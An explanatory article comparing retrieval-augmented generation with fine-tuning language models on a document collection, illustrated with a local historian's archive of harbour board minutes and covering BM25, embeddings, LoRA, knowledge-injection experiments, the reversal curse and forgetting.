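# Retrieval plus summarisation compared with training a language model on a document collection, and where it fails

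## How looking passages up differs from training on them

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token after another, a token being roughly three quarters of an English word. It makes these predictions using its weights, billions of numbers set by training on a very large body of text. There are two main ways to have such a model answer questions about a particular collection of documents, or corpus. In retrieval plus summarisation, more commonly called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the corpus for passages relevant to each question and the model writes an answer from them. In fine-tuning, the owner of the corpus trains an existing model further on the documents, so that it answers from its weights.

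Suppose a local historian has 40,000 scanned pages of harbour board minutes and newspapers from a port town, converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR) software. A photograph from August 1911 shows pickets at the dock gate, and she wants to know why the dockers struck. At 500 words a page, the collection runs to 20 million words, or about 27 million tokens, which is too much to give a model with every question. The pages have never been online, so a public model probably hasn't been trained on them, but it may well give her a cause anyway. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn at the start of the retrieval chapter in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that language models sometimes make up answers that sound reasonable.

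### Looking passages up

The software first cuts the documents into passages. Davis (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Web Archives*, describes building such a system from thousands of archived pages of a television fan wiki. He chose passages of about 512 tokens, each sharing about 50 tokens with the next, so that sentences near a cut would keep their context. The historian's collection would yield about 58,000 passages of that size. The software labels each passage with its document, date and page.

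Next comes an index, and there are two common kinds. For keyword search, the software makes a list of every word in the collection and, next to each word, the passages that contain it and how often. Given a question, it fetches the passages that share at least one word with it and ranks them, usually with a formula called BM25. The formula dates from the 1990s, and *Latent Terms* (2026) still describes it as surprisingly competitive with neural methods. In the version that Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, takes from the widely used search library Lucene, the score of a passage $d$ for a question $q$ is

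$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\times\frac{f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the question. $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$, so the logarithm is larger for rarer words. $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the length of the passage in words, and $L$ is the average passage length.

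The other two symbols, $k_1$ and $b$, are settings. $k_1$ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score. With $k_1=1.2$, in a passage of average length, the second factor is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten. $b$ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the formula marks down long passages, since longer passages contain more words of every sort. Common values are 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for $b$. Several variants of the formula are in use, but the choice between them hardly matters. Lù compared five of them on fifteen test collections and found their average scores within half a point of each other on a 100-point scale.

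Keyword search has an old weakness, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the vocabulary mismatch problem: the person asking has to guess the words that the writer used. Embedding search is the usual answer to it. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,024 of them in Davis's system). Training has shaped the encoder so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software encodes all the passages once, in advance, then encodes each question as it arrives and compares directions by cosine similarity:

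$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

In this formula, $q$ and $d$ are the vectors of the question and the passage, and $q_i$ and $d_i$ are their $i$-th numbers. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products $q_i d_i$. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the result depend only on their directions ($|d|$ is now the length of a vector, not a count of words). The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

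Three invented passages, A, B and C, show how much the two methods can differ. They make up the whole collection, and the historian types "Why did the dockers strike?" An encoder would normally produce the vectors, but here each vector has two numbers, picked by hand to keep the arithmetic short. The question's vector is (4, 3).

| Passage | Words | Vector | BM25 score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
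| A. "Lightning strike damages crane; dockers unhurt." | 6 | (−5, 12) | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| B. "Quay labourers walked out over reduced wages." | 7 | (12, 5) | 0 | 0.97 |
| C. "Dockers elect new union secretary." | 5 | (5, 12) | 0.23 | 0.86 |

For BM25, only "dockers" and "strike" count, since "why", "did" and "the" occur in none of the passages. "Dockers" occurs in two passages of the three, which gives it a rarity weight of ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.47. "Strike" occurs in one and gets ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98. Passage A has exactly the average length of six words, so with $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$ its second factor is 1/2.2 = 0.45 for each word, and its score is 0.45 × (0.47 + 0.98) = 0.66. Passage C contains only "dockers" and is a little shorter than average, which comes to 0.49 × 0.47 = 0.23. Passage B shares no word with the question and scores nothing. (The 1 inside the logarithm matters in so small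 a collection. Without it the weight of "dockers" would be ln 0.6, or −0.51, and a passage would lose points for containing the word.)

Cosine similarity reverses the ranking. The question's vector has length 5 and each passage's has length 13, so each sum of products is divided by 5 × 13 = 65. Passage B's sum is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63, which gives 63/65, or 0.97. Passage C scores 56/65 and passage A scores 16/65. Keyword search ranks the lightning passage first and cannot find the wage dispute, while embedding search ranks the wage dispute first.

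Keyword search can work better than embedding search when a question contains a surname or a ship's name, which an encoder may confuse with similar names. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, compared the two kinds of search in otherwise identical systems. On questions that people had typed into Google, the system with embedding search gave the exact answer 44.0% of the time, against 31.8% with BM25, a keyword method. On a fact-checking test, BM25 was slightly ahead, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims centred on named people and things, as many archival questions do.

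Having one network read the question and the passage together is more accurate than either method. But the network then has to run on every passage for each question, or 58,000 times per question in the historian's case, so systems that use this method generally apply it only to re-sort the best results of a search that needs less computation.

After the ranking, the software puts the best $k$ passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question and an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". Davis used 5 to 10 passages. The model then predicts its answer token by token as usual, but from a prompt that includes the passages, and its weights don't change.

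References can be added to an answer in two ways. The software can attach the labels of the passages it put into the prompt. It copies these labels from the index, so they always refer to real passages. Alternatively, the prompt can instruct the model to cite a passage number after each statement, which is more useful to a historian who wants to check a single sentence. But the model predicts that number like any other token, so the cited passage may not support the statement.

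### Where the name comes from

The term retrieval-augmented generation comes from Lewis and colleagues. They divided what a system can draw on into a parametric memory, meaning the weights of the model, and a non-parametric memory, which in their case was an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system differed from most that now carry the name. A typical system today takes a finished model and hands it all the passages in one prompt, with no training anywhere. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together on pairs of questions and answers, and in one of their two versions the model considered each passage separately:

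$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the top passages from the search. Each passage $z$ contributes the probability of $y$ given $z$, multiplied by the relevance score of $z$.

Both halves of the method are much older. Jurafsky and Martin describe a 1964 system, Protosynthex, that built a query from the content words of a question and ranked candidate sentences by how many words they shared with the question. It then picked the sentence whose grammatical structure best matched the question's. The US government has sponsored the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly comparison of search systems, since 1992, and the conference added a question-answering track in 1999.

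The summarisation half was already studied as query-focused summarisation. According to *QuOTeS* (2023), this began as a task at the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, where systems had to write a fluent, organised answer to a complex question from 25 to 50 documents. *Improve Query Focused Abstractive Summarization by Incorporating Answer Relevance* (2021) puts the average input at about 20,000 words and the average summary at about 244. Work in this field handled the long input by retrieving the sentences relevant to the question and then summarising them, so it was already a form of retrieval plus summarisation. However, the organisers of the 2005 task chose the documents for the systems, while the historian has to rely on the search to find the right ones.

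### Training on the documents

The other route dispenses with the search. The historian, or more likely someone she hires, takes a model whose weights are open to change and trains it on her pages. At each position in the text the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares this with the token that does come next. The measure of error, or loss, which Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* sets out, is

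$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $T$ for the number of predictions in the batch of text, $w_1,\dots,w_t$ for the tokens so far and $w_{t+1}$ for the true next token. Suppose the text so far is "Quay labourers walked out over reduced", the true next token is "wages", and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

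Training raises a sentence's probability through the weight update, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch. The update makes the sentence, and text like it, somewhat more probable, but does not store the sentence as a separate record.

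Continued pretraining resumes the developers' original training on new text, in this case the documents alone, with no questions or labels. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses pairs, such as the question "Why did the dockers strike?" with the answer "Over reduced wages". The loss has the same form but counts only the tokens of the answer. This trains the model to answer questions, which is what the historian wants, but a person or another model has to write the pairs first, and the model gets no training on facts that the pairs leave out.

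Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a choice about which numbers to train, and it works with plain documents as well as with pairs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (In practice a constant factor scales the product $BA$.) $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model begins exactly as it was, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In GPT-3, a large model of 2020, such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and as many columns, about 151 million numbers. With $r=4$, $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304. The adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for the whole model took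 up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the weights.

A course lecture, *Finetuning and Adaptation* (2026), lists LoRA as the general default, but the original evidence for it is narrower than that may suggest. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on tasks such as classifying sentences, summarising chats and turning questions into database queries. Those tasks mostly require a new skill, and none requires a model to learn the contents of a large document collection, such as 27 million tokens of harbour board minutes.

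Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that looking passages up consistently produced more correct answers than continued pretraining.

### Adding, correcting and deleting a document

With retrieval plus summarisation, the collection is stored as readable text in an index outside the model. If a new box of minutes turns up, the software splits the text into passages and adds them to the index. The historian can correct an OCR error by editing the passage and having the software index it again, and she can withdraw a document by deleting its entries.

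Lewis and colleagues tested how much a retrieval system's answers depend on its index. They listed 82 positions of world leadership whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same system who held them, using a Wikipedia index from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other. Replacing the index therefore updated the system's answers without retraining.

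Indexing can be slow. Davis's first attempt, with an existing tool and uncleaned pages, took more than a week on a laptop. With cleaned text and better use of the laptop's graphics processor, it took a few hours. Adding one document takes little work, but changing the encoder or the passage length means indexing everything again.

Training stores information from the documents in the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin report that factual knowledge seems to be stored in the network's large feedforward layers. No weight belongs to a particular page, however. Each update averages over a batch of text and can change every weight being trained, so what the model learned from any one document is mixed with what it learned from the others. Adding a document means training again. Correcting one means training on the corrected version, which may not outweigh the old one. A document has no separate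 entry to delete, so the sure way to remove it is to return to the weights from before the model was trained on the collection and train again without that document.

LoRA training is easy to undo, because subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, but this removes the whole collection at once. If a family wants one letter withdrawn, the historian has to train a new adapter on the rest of the collection.

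The same difference explains why only retrieval offers traceability, the ability to follow a claim back to the text it supposedly rests on. Retrieval leaves a record of exactly which passages were in the prompt. A trained model answering closed-book, with no documents in the prompt, computes each token from all its weights together, and no record connects the word "wages" to a page of the minutes. It can still write "Harbour Board Minutes, 14 August 1911", but it predicts that citation as it predicts any other text. Searching afterwards for a page that supports the answer is a sensible precaution, but it brings back the index that training was supposed to replace.

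A record of the prompt doesn't fully show where an answer came from, because the model can still use what it learned in training. On questions taken from Google searches, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was right in 11.8% of the cases in which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it wrote about Hemingway using five retrieved passages, one passage strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but that influence faded after the first token, and the model could finish the title from its weights. This does no harm with a famous novelist, but if the subject is a dock strike in a small town, the model may fill in the usual cause of dock strikes rather than the cause of that one.

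### Three ways to go wrong

Jurafsky and Martin define a hallucination as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. This definition is too coarse for work with sources, because an answer can be true even when nothing in the archive supports it. The historian could encounter three different errors, and each requires a different check.

The search may miss the right passage. Keyword search over the three invented passages misses passage B, which shares no word with the question, and raising $k$ does not help. The usual measure is recall at $k$, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ results. With passage B as the only relevant one, recall at 1 is 0 for keyword search and 1 for embedding search. What the model does after a miss depends partly on its instructions. Davis instructed his model not to guess, and it often replied that it could not find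 the information, though he warns that even the best models sometimes fail to follow this instruction. An answer written from the wrong passages can describe each of them accurately, so the historian cannot detect the miss by checking references unless she already knows that passage B exists. A model trained on the documents has no search step that can fail, but it can still answer wrongly when the correct fact is stored in its weights.

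An unsupported claim is a statement, true or false, that its cited source does not support. Suppose the search does find passage B, and the model writes, "In August 1911 the dockers struck because the harbour board had cut their wages by a tenth", citing B. The passage mentions labourers, a walkout and reduced wages, but no date, employer or figure. All three details may be correct, and the date may be in the passage's label, but the historian who repeats the sentence with that reference is citing B for details it does not contain. To catch this, she has to open the cited passage and check it against each sentence she means to use.

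Fabrication means inventing a source or inventing what a real source contains. The model might cite a letter from the harbour master in a volume that the archive does not hold, or quote a speech by the new union secretary from passage C, which reports an election but no speech. The invented quotation is also unsupported, so the line between the two errors is not sharp, but an overreaching summary usually adds to something in the passage, while a fabricated quotation has no basis in it. A reader can catch the invented volume by checking the catalogue, and the invented speech by searching the passage for the quoted words. Software that copies its references from an index cannot invent a volume, but a model that writes its own references can, whether it looks passages up or was trained on them.

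## A controlled test of looking facts up against training on the raw text

A fair comparison of looking facts up and training on the raw text requires facts that were not in the model's original training data. Recent news works well because that data stops at a known date.

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of looking facts up and training on the raw text. They used three models with about seven billion weights each (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Orca 2 7B). They collected Wikipedia passages on events in the United States from August to November of that year, after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, wrote four multiple-choice questions about each passage and picked the two most specific. A manual check left 910 questions with four options each, so guessing would get 25%.

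One copy of each model went through continued pretraining on the passages, for at most five passes over the text. Another copy kept its original weights and received passages from an embedding search along with each question. To score an answer, Ovadia and colleagues computed how probable the model made the text of each option and counted the most probable one as its choice. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

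| Model | Unaided | Trained on the passages | Trained on paraphrases too | Retrieval | Retrieval with the paraphrase-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval added 39 points to Mistral's score and training on the passages added two. Training made Llama 2 worse than guessing. Combining the two methods was no improvement either, since all three models did better with retrieval alone. (The unaided scores are above 25% partly because a model can work out some answers from older knowledge.)

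GPT-4 paraphrased each passage ten times, keeping the information the same, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in the training text. The best model trained on paraphrases was still far less accurate than retrieval.

The set-up favoured retrieval somewhat, because each question came from one passage in the index and the search only had to find that passage. The gaps were smaller when Ovadia and colleagues used exam questions in five subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, where the models had probably seen much of the material before. Mistral scored 71.3% on prehistory unaided, 71.9% after training and 75.0% with retrieval. Retrieval still beat training in 28 of the 30 comparisons, although its published scores are the best over several values of $k$, which inflates them. On anatomy, Mistral's score with retrieval ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on $k$, but even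 the lowest score beat the 57.0% from training.

### A trained model that beat retrieval

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, in which a trained model did best. The researchers split Wikipedia's accounts of American events in 2024 into 200-token passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions per passage. This gave over 10,000 four-option questions, all multi-hop, meaning that each answer requires combining two or more facts.

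Mistral 7B answered 27.6% of the questions correctly unaided, barely better than guessing. Continued pretraining raised this to 32.0%, retrieval to 65.4%, and supervised fine-tuning to 81.3%. The methods ranked in the same order for two versions of Llama 2, which scored 67.2% and 75.3% respectively with retrieval, and 83.2% and 88.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

The 81.3% is hard to compare with the other figures. The model was trained on questions generated by DeepSeek and tested on questions generated by GPT-4, but both sets came from the same passages. A 200-token passage (about 150 words) contains only a handful of facts worth asking about, so the training questions probably covered many of the tested facts, with the right answers marked. The historian would have that advantage only for facts that her own question-and-answer pairs already covered.

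The supervised model also answered differently, because Yang and colleagues gave it a classification head, an extra layer that outputs one score per option and no text. It can choose among four causes of a dock strike but can't write an explanation of one. The other versions had to make the correct letter, A, B, C or D, the most probable next token, and a model without practice may do this badly even when it has the fact. Unaided Mistral did much better in the 2023 test, which scored the text of the options, though the questions were different too. A classifier trained on thousands of machine-written questions can also pick up patterns in how the questions were written, for example if the correct option tends to be the longest. Training on some events and testing on others would have separated knowledge of the events from skill at the test.

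The 32.0% for continued pretraining is probably too low. Yang and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on only two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They also describe a general limit of 300 tokens per training text, but the passages for continued pretraining were 1,000 tokens long, with a new one starting every 800 tokens. If the limit applied to these passages, training skipped more than half of the text.

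The multi-hop questions were easier for retrieval than their name suggests, because all the facts needed for a question were in the same 200 tokens and one good search result could supply them. The test therefore doesn't show how well retrieval works when the evidence is spread over many documents. In both experiments, retrieval beat brief training on the raw text by a wide margin when the facts were new. The models in both date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, so the scores themselves should not be used to predict how a system built today would perform.

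### Does fine-tuning teach only behaviour?

People who build these systems often say that fine-tuning teaches behaviour and retrieval supplies facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) reached a similar but more careful conclusion, that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

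An experiment on personal records fits the saying well. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) used seven tasks that require a model to imitate a particular person, such as predicting the star rating someone gave in a product review or writing a headline in a journalist's style. For each task, they trained one LoRA adapter on many people's records, then tested it on people whose records were not in the training data. The retrieval method put the person's four most relevant past records into the prompt of the model without the adapter.

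The adapter without retrieval beat the untrained model with retrieval on six of the seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. On tagging films, the adapter was 46.8% accurate and the untrained model 27.8%. The adapter had no information about the people in the test, so it must have improved by learning the task itself, such as which tags exist and how people generally apply them.

The exception was a task in which the model had to decide which of two references a researcher had cited. The evidence for this is in the researcher's earlier papers. The untrained model scored 50.0%, which is chance. The adapter alone scored 53.6% and retrieval alone 54.9%, but the two together scored 71.6%. Apparently the model made little use of the earlier papers until it was trained to use them. The combination was also best on the other six tasks, whereas training had made retrieval worse in the test by Ovadia and colleagues.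 The results probably differ because Geyko and colleagues trained on examples of the task, while Ovadia and colleagues trained on plain text about the news.

However, the saying is false as a rule about what fine-tuning can do. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 16,000 short questions, half about facts it already knew and half about facts it didn't. The model learned 94.6% of the new facts when they trained all the weights, and 94.1% when they trained only the feedforward layers, where factual knowledge seems to be stored. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1.0% of the new facts, but it still learned the question-and-answer format and got 94.6% of the familiar questions right.

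This casts more doubt on the scores from the 2024 events, because the adapters in that test were all in attention layers. If they worked like the attention-only training that Kaplan and colleagues tried, continued pretraining was unlikely to store the news, and the supervised model's 81.3% reflects skill at the test more than knowledge of the events. This is only a suspicion, because the models and settings differ.

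Models can also learn facts from ordinary documents. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 117 recent news articles and asked it 468 questions to answer in its own words. Continued pretraining on the original articles improved accuracy little. They then had a model rewrite each article up to 40 times in four styles: simple words for a toddler, Wikipedia style, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. Accuracy rose with the number of rewrites, until it was nearly as high as when a keyword search put the best-matching whole article into the prompt.

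That result should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rewrites, and may have produced similar questions in both. Without the question-and-answer rewrites, the trained model came close only to a weaker form of retrieval, which used five 512-token passages instead of the whole article. Llama 2 could do the rewriting itself, though, and for plain paraphrases the choice of rewriting model made no clear difference.

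There is also slight evidence that training helps with questions whose answer isn't written down in any one place. A small pilot in *CRMA* (2026), on collections of personal notes, compared a fine-tuned model of 1.1 billion weights with retrieval that used a much stronger model to write the answers. The fine-tuned model still did better on questions that called for an inference from the notes, and in one collection it won all ten comparisons, though ten is a very small sample.

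### Why reading a text once stores so little

The training objective explains much of why a model needs 40 versions of an article when a person would need one or two. Training on "Quay labourers walked out over reduced wages" makes "reduced wages" likelier after "Quay labourers walked out over". But the historian asks "Why did the dockers strike?", and no update has directly raised the probability of "reduced wages" after those words. Whether training on the original sentence also makes that answer likelier depends on how similarly the model represents the two contexts.

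The training curves in the 2023 news test fit this account. Mistral's loss dropped sharply after each full pass over the passages, a sign that it was memorising the wording, but its score on the questions barely changed. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that a model has to be trained on a fact in many different forms to learn it. Rewording gives the model more contexts that lead to the same fact, so some developers now rewrite whole collections before training on them.

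Larger models store far more facts, but rare ones are still hard for them to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Letting the model reason before it answered narrowed this gap but did not close it. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is much better known than a harbour board minute that exists in a single copy.

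A model fine-tuned on a fact in one word order can fail to recall it in the reverse order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed the piece, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked about the name. When it had learned facts with the name first, it did no better at producing the name from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the same training set.

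Thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, because every paraphrase kept the original order. The model had learned to predict B after A, but next-token training on that order doesn't train it to predict A after B. So rewording has to change the order of the names and facts to help. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a model trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well.

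The problem is easy to overlook with famous facts because text from the internet probably contains them in both orders, as *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out. It showed up with somewhat less famous ones. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Newer models do better. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse, and that reasoning before answering cut the gap from nine points to two. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

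Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found the reversal curse for facts that appear only in fine-tuning. With ordinary training, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, got close to 0% on reversed facts. They then placed a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model had to fill in the start from the end. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. The model's internal states suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact that works both ways.

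If the minutes record once that "Mr Pascoe took the chair of the strike committee", a model trained on that page may be able to say what Pascoe did but fail when the historian asks who chaired the committee. Retrieval avoids this because BM25 ignores word order, and Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed a fact without trouble when the fact was in its prompt.

### What new facts do to old ones

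Training on new facts can also damage what the model knew before. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". They asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

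The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test fell, and a simple linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly so far. Accuracy is in per cent. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has mastered the known half. Accuracy falls to 36.4% if training continues until the model has mastered the unknown half too. After 50 passes over a set with only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that it had always got right before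 fine-tuning.

Stopping training after five to ten passes avoided nearly all of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. Early stopping therefore doesn't help someone who wants to teach the model a new collection.

Kaplan and colleagues later found a better remedy, called self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the model further with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. In the experiment with 16,000 questions, accuracy on other familiar facts fell about 15 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about two with self-distillation. The model still learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA gave no such protection while the model was learning new facts.

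They also tested where the damage comes from by teaching the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real facts fell by 10.3 points when the names were pieced together from real ones, like "Bergadena", but by 2.1 when they were random codes. Before any training, the model's internal vectors for the realistic names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to those of real cities, against 0.45 for the codes. Two intermediate kinds of name fell in between on both measures. With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and at most four for the codes. New facts therefore seem to overwrite old ones mainly when the model's vectors for their names are similar. An archive full of ordinary surnames, streets and ships is the unfavourable case, and the facts most at risk would be those about similar people and places.

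Both of these studies trained on question-and-answer pairs, but continued pretraining has a related drawback. Abonizio and colleagues also gave their models seven general tests unrelated to the news. Scores rose slightly after a little training, then tended to fall as the amount of rewritten text grew, so the rewriting that helped the models learn the articles also put their other abilities at risk. Retrieval lowered the general scores more than most of the training methods did, because the software put a news article in front of every question, relevant or not. That problem is much easier to fix, since the weights are unchanged and the software can skip the search when a question has nothing to do with the collection.

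## Training on a rewritten corpus: EntiGraph, Active Reading and SPA

In the test by Abonizio and colleagues, training came close to matching retrieval once a model had rewritten each news article up to 40 times. Other researchers have since generated up to 3,200 versions per passage, and on a few tests their trained models do about as well as a model given the text along with the question.

### EntiGraph

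In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, from a reading test called QuALITY. GPT-4 Turbo expanded these to 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original. They also tried plain paraphrasing, but stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising too slowly.

Their own recipe, EntiGraph, gets its variety from combinations. The model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three names from the list and writes about how they are related in that text. A set of minutes with 30 names in it has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so there is no shortage of things to write about. (*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, specifies all the pairs but only some of the triples.)

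It may seem odd that this helps, since the rewritings are supposed to add no facts. Yang, Band and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links between names. The source states some links outright. Each rewriting picks two names and, if a chain of stated links connects them, writes the direct link down. Accuracy after $t$ rewritings is then roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

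Here $p$ is the share of links that the source states and $C$ is the share that can be deduced from it. Some links are easier to reach than others, so the formula groups them into kinds. $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links that are of kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that a single rewriting produces a given link of that kind. If $a_k$ is 0.001, the link has a 63% chance of turning up within 1,000 rewritings and 95% within 3,000. Accuracy therefore climbs quickly, then slowly, and levels off at $p+C$. The formula fits the measured scores well.

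EntiGraph writes about one document at a time, so it can miss connections between documents in an archive. Suppose one page of the minutes lists Mr Pascoe as chairman of the strike committee and another records that the committee met at the Ship Inn. If the software treats the pages as separate documents, the text it generates won't link Pascoe to the inn, though the trained model might still make the connection.

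The test used 4,609 four-option questions. Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, answered 39.5% correctly unaided and 56.2% after training on the rewritings. Training on the original texts slightly lowered its score. It scored 60.4% with retrieval alone and 62.6% with retrieval and training on the rewritings. Adding training to retrieval therefore helped here, unlike in the 2023 news test, but only by about two points.

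Yang, Band and colleagues correctly point out that training gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. But the retrieval score was low mainly because Llama 3 8B wasn't very good at answering from the passages it was given. For 99.6% of the questions, the top eight passages included one from the right article, though not necessarily from the right part of it. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt. Changing the model that reads the passages would have improved answers from this collection far more than training the small one.

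### Active Reading and the claim that training beat the full text

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model propose strategies for learning a document, then apply each one to the document to produce training text. For the minutes, it might propose a timeline of the strike or a quiz on who sat on which committee. In one version, they also tell the model that it is preparing for a trivia competition and have it make up likely questions first.

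The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words of this material and asked it 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Without this training, the model got 7.4% right. It got 15.9% after repeated training on the original articles, 25.7% after training on paraphrases and 47.9% after training on questions and answers. The trivia version of Active Reading raised its score to 66.3%. With the right articles in its prompt instead of this training, the model scored 65.9%.

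This is the basis for saying that a trained model beat one given the full text. The margin is about 14 questions, and the 66.3% comes from the best of ten checkpoints saved during training. The model given the full text was also weak, because it was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to answer questions or follow instructions. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models often give the right answer and then continue into other questions, and that an automatic grader may mark the whole reply wrong. That may have happened here too. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model with the extra training, scored 90.6% with the same articles, so the articles contained most of the answers and the small base model failed to use many of them.

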